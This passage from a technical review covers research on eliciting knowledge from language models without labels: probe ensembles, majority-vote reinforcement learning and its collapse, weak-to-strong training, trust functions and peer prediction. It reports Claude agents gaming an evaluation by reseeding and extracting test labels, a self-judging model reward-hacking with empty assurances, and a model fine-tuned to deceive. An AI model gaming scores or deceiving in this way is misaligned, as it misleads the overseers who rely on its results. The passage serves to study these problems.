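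They also combined the approaches by training a single probe to minimise the CCS loss on the hard examples and give correct answers on the easy ones. They hoped the unlabelled data would show which concepts were salient and the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones. In another attempt, they used an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, in case the truth was among the salient concepts but not the most salient. In one version, they weighted the probes by how well each did on the easy task. In the other, they added the probes one by one and reversed the votes of any probe that disagreed with the ensemble on most examples.

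Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that followed factual accuracy instead of political leaning when prompted to. But they failed to do the same for the online comments, and neither ensembling nor easy labels stopped the methods from being overconfident about political opinions. With the unbalanced commands, no combination scored above 0.75. It isn't surprising that voting helps only sometimes, since there is no particular reason for most probes in an ensemble to agree on the truth rather than on a more conspicuous feature.

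The choice of easy examples may matter more than the way of combining them. Statements about the size of numbers don't mention professors or politics, so training on them can't teach a probe to ignore either. Easy problems on which the professor is sometimes wrong could, because the labels would then match the correct answer rather than the professor's opinion. But a developer has to know about a misleading feature to include examples that contradict it, and people most need the model's help with the features they have failed to notice.

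## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning can combine labelling and training in one loop. A model answers the same problem many times and gets a reward for each answer that matches its most common one, or for answers it gives a high probability. The updated model then produces the next batch of answers and the rewards for them. Accuracy often improves at first, sometimes as much as with gold labels. With more training, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls, much as Shrivastava and colleagues saw when their model relabelled its data during fine-tuning.

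### Votes and confidence as rewards

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on unlabelled problems from the task it will face, often the test questions themselves. The procedure for each problem is:

1. The model writes several solutions, for example eight.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the label.
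4. Every solution that ends in that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. The optimiser makes the rewarded solutions more probable, and the updated model answers the next batch.

Suppose eight solutions to the pencil problem end in 29, 29, 31, 29, 43, 29, 31 and 29. The most common answer, 29, becomes the label, and the five solutions that end in it earn the reward, including any that reached it through an error such as "3 × 12 = 38". Later methods such as *TTVS* (2026) keep the same reward.

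Voting only works if a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so it suits maths better than essays. Confidence rewards avoid this comparison by using the probabilities the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Some reward a high probability for the whole solution. Others reward low entropy, meaning the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next tokens. Another, called self-certainty, gives a higher reward the further the model is from giving every possible next token the same probability.

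*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these rewards intrinsic, because they come entirely from the model being trained. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) External rewards come from a source outside the model. For example, a model can earn a reward for correctly predicting the next words of an existing document, or for writing a program that passes its tests.

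### How the favourite answer grows

Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(R/β). With majority voting, the reward R is 1 for the favourite answer and 0 for every other. If the favourite starts with probability p, its probability after one full round of training is:

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ gives a simpler relation between the odds before and after:

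p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each round therefore multiplies the favourite's odds by e^(1/β), which is about 2 when β ≈ 1.44. In one example, the favourite is wrong and starts at 40%, while the correct answer starts at 35%.

| Round | Wrong favourite | Correct answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 18% |
| 2 | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| 3 | 84% | 9% | 7% |

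If the correct answer had started at 40% instead, it would have risen to 84% by the same arithmetic. The reward is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which answer starts with a lead of five percentage points.

The growth continues because every round measures the penalty from the current model. A penalty for moving away from the original model would hold the favourite at 57%. In practice, the penalty is often weak or absent. He and colleagues used none by default, and when they added one with β = 0.005, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to a conflict between the reward and the penalty. But at that β, the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the penalty may have been too weak.

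He and colleagues prove that the favourite's probability converges to 1 if the favourite never changes and every update makes progress towards the optimum in the formula. The proof uses a stricter version of the second assumption, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. Without it, the probability could rise by ever smaller amounts and level off at, say, 60%. If every update reached the optimum, the total probability of the other answers would eventually be multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is a half in the example.

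To check the theorem, the researchers trained a model on four maths problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers per step. The most common answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Ordinary runs use far fewer answers, often eight, so a close runner-up can sometimes win the vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this sampling error from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the paper bounds the chance that a vote among m samples misses the model's most likely answer by exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²), where ρ is the probability that a sample is correct. With ρ = 0.6 and 101 samples, the bound is 13% and the exact figure is about 2%, so the vote is almost always right. With ρ = 0.4 and the same number of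 samples, the vote is wrong about 98% of the time. More samples reduce the sampling error, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, they make the vote more likely to be wrong.

### Accuracy rises, then falls

He et al. used majority voting to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems. On three sets of competition problems, it initially matched or outperformed the same model trained with gold labels. Then its accuracy fell while its answers increasingly agreed with one another.

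The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by varying four training settings for each of five intrinsic rewards, but this mostly changed when the collapse happened. Majority voting collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. Larger votes are more reliable, but they also strengthen the model's favourite answer faster. The most stable combination of settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

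Not all of He and colleagues' results fit their conclusion that collapse is inevitable. With self-certainty as the reward, performance neither collapsed nor improved much, whatever the number of answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions also stayed stable throughout its run with majority voting. The theorem covers only majority voting. The paper sketches a proof for most of the confidence rewards and leaves self-certainty to a separate analysis.

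The rewards also fail in different ways. The probability of a whole solution is the product of its token probabilities, so it is usually higher for short solutions. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token solution has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token solution less than 0.003%. Training on this reward produced very brief answers. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty degraded more gradually.

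*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 both to a question about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel, even though its working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and τ₀/k. It received the full reward because all its final answers agreed on 0. The model could evidently still do the science, so scoring only its final answers would have missed an ability that the training was meant to bring out.

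He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 maths problems one at a time, rewarding high-probability solutions. They compared the answers the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its answer was correct. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two problems that improved, the solution with the highest reward was usually correct already.

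Training on one problem can still help with another. The researchers chose six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The model's answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Direct training had also improved its answers to those two, so its confidence already favoured correct solutions there. The training probably transferred a general tendency to commit to the most probable answer.

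Such transfer might explain a result that goes beyond the theorem. If training only sharpened each problem separately, a single answer from the trained model could be no more accurate than a vote among a very large number of answers from the original model. He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, without their answers. A single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 50.8% for a vote among 1,024 answers from the original model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 48.9% and 37.3%. The researchers interpret this as a real gain in what the models can solve. But the differences amount to only about 5 and 3.5 problems, and the researchers mention concerns that test problems may have leaked into the training data of such models.

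### Why more problems can make it worse

Whether training collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He et al. trained on random subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, using 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions. Training on the 40 problems from the AMC 2023 competition was also stable and improved accuracy on both those problems and AIME 2024.

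Training on a small set of problems can improve accuracy even when the labels are wrong. The researchers selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer, which served as the label, was wrong. After 100 steps the most common answer to every problem was still wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. A higher score on other problems is therefore poor evidence that the labels were right. Some of the gain may come from learning the answer format, which is how other researchers cited in the paper explain the early improvement.

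He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. They found that training on 512 problems moved the model's output probabilities about twice as far from the original as training on 32. A factor of two seems small to explain the difference between no collapses and certain collapse. It also doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to unrelated problems.

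Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. Some changes to a network affect mainly one problem, while others create a shared bias that shifts every answer in the same direction, such as towards "yes" or 0. With 32 training problems and 32 in each update, every update strengthens the model's favoured answer to each problem. With 16,384 problems, each one is used only once every 512 updates, but the shared bias can grow at every update. A larger set therefore gives the bias more time to grow before the model has settled on answers to the individual problems.

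The bias grows only while the model is undecided. Ding considers yes-or-no problems with three sampled answers each. If the model answers "yes" with probability p, training changes the log-odds of "yes" on average in proportion to:

F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Two problems with p = 60% and p = 40% have effects of 0.048 and −0.048 on the shared bias, which cancel out. If chance adds a small bias towards "yes" that raises the probabilities to about 65% and 45%, the effects become 0.068 and −0.025, so the bias grows. If the problems had started at 95% and 5%, the same bias would have raised them to about 96% and 6%, with effects of 0.035 and −0.050, and the bias would have shrunk. For pairs like these, the bias grows when the starting probabilities are between 21% and 79%, and shrinks when they are outside that range.

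Ding derives an approximate number of problems above which the shared bias wins:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · G)

Here λ is how strongly the bias affects each problem, δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the bias, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. In simulations where 80% of the initial favourites were right and λ was 0.1, the threshold was about 536 problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% below the threshold, but above it every problem ended up with the same answer and accuracy fell to 50%. The threshold depends on the choice of λ, and values from 0.035 to 0.28 moved it from 5,750 problems to 60, so its similarity to He and colleagues' threshold is not a successful prediction. When every problem started outside the undecided range, no answers changed, even in runs ten times as long.

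A more direct test used small neural networks that read six digits and judge whether the first three add up to more than the last three. In one version, Ding subtracted the network's output for the same digits with the halves swapped, which cancels any bias common to all inputs. None of this version's 168 runs collapsed, but 335 of 336 did when Ding added a strong shared bias term. One of the ordinary networks collapsed in none of its six runs with 16 problems, but in all six with 512 or more.

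These experiments show convincingly that a shared direction can cause collapse, but Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory also doesn't reliably predict whether a given network will collapse. Predictions from measurements taken before training were right in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs although the theory allowed almost no growth of the shared bias. Ding's simulations also tolerated more problems when each vote used more samples, whereas He and colleagues found that larger votes hastened collapse. Ding measured a threshold and He and colleagues measured a collapse time, but the theory doesn't explain the contrast.

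Rewarding the model for keeping its answers balanced across each batch stopped Ding's network from giving every input the same answer. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the network learned to split the inputs evenly by an arbitrary rule. Ding also suggests training first on problems where the model is already confident, but did not test this. R-Zero, one of the systems in He and colleagues' survey, takes nearly the opposite approach by rewarding one model for writing problems on which another is about 50% confident.

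*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also looks at whole batches instead of single problems, and examines whether the errors in the voted rewards share a component. Wrong votes partly cancel if they push the parameters in unrelated directions, but add up if they push in the same direction.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

A model can also reward itself by judging its own answers, which should work better when checking is easier than solving. He et al. tried this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 takes some search, but checking 3 × 5 + 7 takes one calculation. The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct.

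This worked much better than an entropy reward. The accuracy of the model's verdicts dropped around step 200, as the model learned to produce expressions that the check wrongly accepted. Accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. A version of the 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. The pretrained version succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts.

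He and colleagues class this as an external reward, although the verdict comes from the model itself. The simplicity of the check protects the reward from being gamed. Without that protection, a model that judges itself can learn to raise its reward without becoming more accurate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was rewarded for evaluating its own solutions favourably. Its accuracy eventually dropped sharply while its reward rose, and its solutions came to include empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the evaluator correct answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

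### When sharpening is enough

Defenders of intrinsic rewards can reply that elicitation requires sharpening. By the same formula, training with gold labels also raises the probability of answers the model already gives. If the model's most common answers are mostly right, its majority votes can replace those labels and save the cost of labelling. A correct answer can win a large enough vote with only 7% of the samples if no wrong answer exceeds 5%. Developers can also use small sets of problems and stop training early.

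This is a good argument for tasks where the model's confidence tracks correctness, and the early results in maths support it. It is weaker for abilities that a model rarely shows. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and makes the same mistake in 30%. After three rounds of training that each double the odds of its most common answer, the mistake reaches 77% and the correct answer falls to about 0.6%, which makes the hidden ability harder for an evaluator to find.

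A developer can't tell from the votes alone which situation they are in. Wang and colleagues point out that a wrong favourite with a large majority looks as reliable as a right one, so any test needs some trusted answers. The most direct test is to label a random sample of the training problems, draw perhaps 64 answers to each from the model before training, and count how often the favourite is right. If single answers are right 50% of the time and favourites 65%, sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately would move accuracy towards 65%. With 100 labelled problems, the 65% estimate is uncertain by about nine percentage points in either direction.

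It also helps to look separately at the problems where nearly all of the model's answers agree, since training is unlikely to correct a mistake there. But if people can label only the easier problems, a good result is only weak evidence about the hard ones.

He et al. propose a different measure, the model collapse step. They train a model with majority voting and compare each answer's reward with the reward a gold label would have given. The collapse step is the training step at which the two rewards agree for fewer than 1% of answers. "Collapse" here means failure within one training run, not the model collapse caused by repeated retraining. Among seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from reinforcement learning with gold labels, and measuring the collapse step used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training runs.

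He et al. say that this measure requires no gold labels, but the agreement rate that defines it can't be calculated without them. The evidence is also weaker than a test of seven models would suggest. In the faster version of the test, three models collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195, so the test mainly separates two groups. The measure may help a developer choose which model to train, but it doesn't show whether the votes are right on a particular set of problems.

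A good result on the untrained model can't rule out a bias that develops during training. A short trial run can reveal one if the developer sets aside some gold-labelled problems and stops when accuracy on them falls. Counting how often the same final answer appears for unrelated problems needs no labels and would have caught the model that always answered 0. It would not have caught the Ding network that gave confident, balanced answers but was no more accurate than chance.

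## Labels from a weaker model

A less capable model (the weak teacher) can label the training data for a more capable one (the strong student). The labels then reflect the teacher's systematic mistakes instead of the student's, and a weak teacher makes more of them. Students often outperform their teachers anyway. They come closest to the performance they would reach with gold labels when the teacher's mistakes are scattered, or when researchers can pick out the labels that are probably right. The most successful way of picking out those labels requires some gold labels.

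### The 2023 experiment at OpenAI

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced the approach to study a future problem: people may have to supervise models that are much better than they are at the task in question. In the experiment, a small model takes the place of the human supervisor:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels and have it label new examples.
2. They fine-tune a larger pretrained model on those labels.
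3. They fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to estimate what it can do with correct supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on gold labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on gold labels 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as gold ones.

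The researchers used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the task of predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer. With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting preferences, the task closest to how developers train assistants, and no method worked consistently in all three settings.

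The researchers also point out two ways their experiment may be easier than the problem it represents. First, GPT-4's training text contains a lot of human-level work, which may make human-level abilities easier to bring out than abilities beyond that level. Second, a strong model has learned a lot about how people answer questions, including the mistakes they make, but may have learned little about the mistakes of a small language model. It could therefore be more likely to copy its supervisor's mistakes when the supervisor is human.

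### Why a student can outperform its teacher

A student model that already understands the task can learn the intended rule from a few labels, but it would need many more to learn exactly where its teacher goes wrong. Learning from these labels works best when the teacher's mistakes have no pattern. A weak teacher's mistakes usually do have a pattern, because they are more common on some kinds of example than on others.

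The effect of a wrong label then depends on the labels around it. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory that a good enough student can correct mistakes that are sparse and surrounded by correct labels on similar examples. Suppose the teacher grades twenty similar solutions to the pencil problem and gets one wrong. The student will probably learn from the nineteen correct labels to grade the twentieth solution correctly. But if the teacher accepts every solution in which two errors cancel out, all the similar examples have the same wrong label, and the student may apply the teacher's rule more consistently than the teacher did.

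According to *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), a strong student's improvement over its weak teacher roughly equals the misfit, the amount by which the trained student disagrees with the teacher's labels. A student that reproduces every label cannot improve on them. If the teacher is wrong on 20% of examples and the student disagrees with it on 15%, always correctly, the student's error rate is 5%, and the improvement of 15 percentage points equals the misfit. But if a third of those disagreements are new mistakes, the error rate is 15%, and the improvement is only 5 points. Without gold labels, a developer can measure the misfit but not how much of it consists of corrections, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that the student has improved.

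Chan and colleagues use the idea about surrounding labels to select training data. They train a model to judge each step in arguments about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. Several automatic graders label every step. The researchers judge a label's reliability by whether the graders agree on it, and separately by whether they also tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps. They then aim for a balanced mix of reliable and doubtful steps, because examples on which all the graders agree are often trivial. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the graders share. The method also still needs gold labels for the outcomes, though not for the steps, because the graders had access to the correct final answer to each question.

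### How weak labels elicit a concept

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses how a student model can learn a concept it only partly knows. In the paper's setup, each example is a point in d-dimensional space, and the correct score for a task depends on one direction. Pretraining has taught the student which s-dimensional subspace contains this direction, but not the direction itself. By analogy, a student might know that grading depends on the final number, the steps and the wording, but not which combination of them counts as "correct". The teacher is a small network that has learned only this task. Its labels show which direction within the subspace predicts the score, and training on them turns some of the student's parameters towards that direction.

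The main condition is that the training examples lie almost entirely within the relevant region. The share outside it must be small compared with 1/√s, which is about 9% when s is 128. The number of examples the student needs then grows with s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on the size of the whole space. The teacher's errors must also be at most about 1/√s, and the function that turns the direction into a score must be even, giving the same value for z and −z. The theory suggests choosing unlabelled examples that closely concern the task, because the student already has the right concepts for those.

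The student also keeps its knowledge of other tasks, as long as enough of its neurons are devoted to them. In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, training on weak labels brought neurons for the target task close to the right direction within 10,000 steps and barely moved neurons for another task. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels hadn't finished learning the target task after 20 million steps, and had already pulled the other task's neurons towards the target task. This doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two runs also used different inputs, and only the weak-label run transformed the labels to make the direction easier to find.

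The accuracy that the proof guarantees is limited by the teacher's error, so the proof also does not show that the student becomes better than its teacher at the target task. Awano and Suzuki say the student surpasses the teacher because it learns the task and keeps abilities that the teacher never had. Their theory therefore supports the idea that weak labels elicit existing knowledge, but it does not explain how the student corrects the teacher's mistakes. The theory also covers only two-layer networks, and the simulation used artificial data.

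### Methods found by Claude agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings and code. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

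Many of the agents' methods combine the teacher's labels with what the student already knows. One of them, which reached 0.78, first measures how strongly the untrained student prefers each reply, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B, and the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. The probability that A is better is then:

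0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

The method trains the student on these probabilities, re-estimates the teacher's reliability from the trained student's predictions, and repeats. Another method, which reached 0.93, uses Contrast-Consistent Search to find a direction in the student's activations and gives more weight to examples where the direction's prediction agrees with the teacher's label. High scores for such methods are evidence that the student knew a lot about the task, but they don't show that weak labels alone would have elicited that knowledge.

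The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a maths dataset, they noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was often correct. On a coding dataset, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and identified which groups had more correct solutions. They also wrote tests and ran the code, which bypasses both the teacher and the student. The tests might be useful to a developer who only wanted correct labels, but a score raised this way doesn't measure how well weak supervision works.

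Other tricks exploited the scoring system, which allowed unlimited submissions and returned a PGR for each. Agents tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. They also extracted test labels by changing the prediction for one example and seeing whether the PGR rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of this. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, at about ten over hundreds of hours.

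Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the system. But unlimited feedback also inflates the scores of legitimate entries, because agents can keep whichever method scores best on the test set, and some of that method's advantage will be luck. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably too high.

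Data that the agents had not optimised for gives a fairer test. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and code, changing only their settings. The best method worked on both, with a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's summary. The other worked on maths but failed on code, because it relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much weaker on code.

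A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, was less successful. The method based on Bayes' rule improved the score by only 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that they measured these preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and never let the model reason first. The full report gives the method used in this trial a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would work on a production model.

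### Trust functions

Instead of changing how the student learns, a developer can discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, do this with a small neural network that reads the teacher's internal state:

1. The teacher answers questions that have gold labels, such as the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark.
2. The researchers record the teacher's activations at the last token of each answer and mark the answer right or wrong.
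3. They train the small network, called a trust function, to predict from the activations whether the answer is right.
4. The teacher answers new questions without gold labels, and the trust function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
5. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The approach relies on evidence that a model's activations can indicate whether an answer is correct even when the model's stated confidence doesn't. The trust function reads the activations after the teacher has answered, which helps it tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On chess puzzles, its AUROC for this task was 0.96 when it used the last token of the answer, compared with 0.74 for the last token of the question.

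Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure success by recovery, which differs from PGR in its starting point:

recovery = (trained student − untrained student) / (student trained on gold labels − untrained student)

On five sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science, Qwen3-14B averaged 79.4% without training and 87.0% after training on gold labels, a gain of 7.6 points. Training on a random selection of labels from Qwen3-0.6B raised the average to 86.0%, recovering 87% of that gain. Training on the same number of trusted labels raised it to 87.1%, recovering 101%.

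PGR would make these results look more alike, because it starts from the teacher's score of 52.6%. The random labels would have a PGR of 33.4/34.4, or 0.97, and the trusted labels 1.00. Even the untrained student, which learned nothing from the teacher, would have a PGR of 26.8/34.4, or 0.78. Recovery is the better measure of what the labels contributed, but it is not directly comparable with the PGR of 0.97 in Anthropic's study.

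The results varied between tasks and model families. All figures are percentages, and the gold-label runs used the same number of examples as the teacher-label runs.

| Task and student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random teacher labels | Trusted labels | Gold labels | Recovery with trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 101 |
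| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 96 |
| AIME maths, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 91 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 | 89 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 110 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 76 |

On knowledge questions, filtering helped OLMo2-13B much more than Qwen3-14B. About four-fifths of the improvement over random labels came from one benchmark, OpenBookQA. The student's accuracy on it was 65.4% before training, 54.2% after training on random labels, and 78.8% after training on trusted labels.

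This result calls for caution because the trust functions may have been trained on the correct answers to many of the questions they filtered. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong average performance to the size of MMLU's training data, about 100,000 labelled examples. But the large training set that comes with MMLU includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, and the researchers may have used that set. The trust functions separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on OpenBookQA and the two ARC benchmarks, with an AUROC of at least 0.996, compared with between 0.69 and 0.85 on SciQ and SocialIQA. Filtering still helped Qwen3-14B on SocialIQA, where it did slightly better than with gold labels, but made little difference on SciQ.

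**Mathematics.** The researchers trained the trust function on one collection of maths problems and used it to filter the teacher's answers to harder ones. They then trained the student on the filtered answers with reinforcement learning and tested it on AIME problems. With Qwen students, recovery was between 89% and 92%, although only 69% of the labels selected by one trust function were correct. Random labels did almost as well in some cases, possibly because reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models at maths even when the rewards are wrong.

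To check this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different teacher and Llama 3.1-8B, which is less prone to the problem, as the student. Random labels made this student worse, while 500 trusted labels brought it close to its performance with gold labels. The paper reports a recovery of 92%, but its accuracy figures give 89%. This is the clearest evidence that filtering can turn harmful labels into useful ones.

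**Chess.** The pretrained models rarely wrote a correct move in the required format, so the researchers first fine-tuned each teacher on 10,000 puzzles with gold labels. The untrained students scored zero for the same reason, so recovery includes the gain from learning to write a move.

Qwen3-14B did better with trusted labels than with gold ones, mainly because of which puzzles the trust function selected. With gold labels on the same selected puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's labels. The trust function tends to select easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because a random set of equally easy puzzles with teacher labels gave only 35.9%. A chess engine also rated some of the teacher's supposedly wrong moves as stronger than the official answer. A developer with gold labels could select puzzles too, so the result doesn't show that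 weak labels are better than gold ones. The two larger OLMo2 students, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, did far worse with trusted labels than with gold ones, although their teacher was much better at chess than the Qwen teacher. The smallest OLMo2 student did about equally well with either.

### Chains of teachers and students

A trained student can then teach a larger model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built such a chain for chess, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, and filtered the labels at each stage. Qwen3-14B scored 48.2% at the end of the chain, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from Qwen3-0.6B and 46.1% when it learned directly from Qwen3-8B. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%, about the same as one round of gold labels.

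The chain worked because each teacher was better than the one before. It also relied on gold labels throughout, because a trust function uses the activations of one particular model and has to be trained afresh for each new teacher. The researchers chose chess because it has enough labelled puzzles to train several trust functions. The experiment shows that models can build on one another's labels when gold labels are available to check every teacher, but not that they could do so without gold labels.

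### What a trust function needs

The gold labels can come from a related task, so the method is useful when people can check familiar problems but not the ones they care about. A trust function can be useful without much labelled data. In one chess experiment, its AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

A developer must also decide how many labels to keep. In the main experiments on knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept as many as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000, and they used gold labels to count them. They also propose a method that needs only a small labelled sample from the target task. It keeps as many labels as it can while the following upper bound on the share of wrong ones stays below a chosen limit:

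U = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here r is the share of wrong labels among the n sample labels that pass the threshold, and δ is the accepted risk that the true share is higher than U. In the chess test, the limit was 10%, δ was 0.1 and about 474 of 3,000 sample puzzles passed. The square root adds 4.9 percentage points, so the threshold met the limit only if at most 5.1% of those 474 labels were wrong. The procedure kept 16% of the available teacher labels, and their actual error rate was below the limit. Strictly, the bound applies to a threshold chosen in advance, but the researchers picked theirs from thousands of candidates. When they corrected for this, no threshold met the 10% limit.

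The related task has to have the same format. A trust function trained on MMLU had an average AUROC of 0.92 on other multiple-choice questions. One trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of 0.56 on the same questions, barely better than guessing. Trust functions evidently don't learn a sign of correctness that works for any kind of answer. This limits their use on unfamiliar work such as a long research report, for which there may be no labelled task with a similar format.

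### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps to predict the answers of other models, so it needs no gold labels. Economists developed it to encourage people to answer honestly when nobody can check their answers, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant is to give the answer that it gave. The expert then reads a second participant's answer and makes the estimate again. The second participant's score is:

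log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the participant earns log 3, or about 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the participant loses about 0.69. Each participant's final score combines the results for all the other answers.

The method works if knowledgeable answers are the most useful for prediction. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who got it wrong is less likely to predict the correct solution. The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants. A model acting as a judge does have to decide which answer is right, and a more capable model can mislead it.

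Qiu, Carroll and Allen tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The participants were four copies of the model, one of them instructed to deceive. The training restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. In a separate test, judges were worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive answers from models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

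These results are more relevant to honesty than to hidden abilities. The training undid a deliberate change to the model and had little effect on models that nobody had trained to deceive. Three of the four participants also had no instructions to deceive, which made honest answers the easiest to predict.

The theory behind peer prediction says that if everyone else answers honestly, no participant can expect to do better by lying. The basic version assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how likely each answer is and how the answers relate to one another. Qiu, Carroll and Allen prove an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts and they all come from the same broad population. The required number of each is:

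(16B/ε) · log(B/ε + k/δ)

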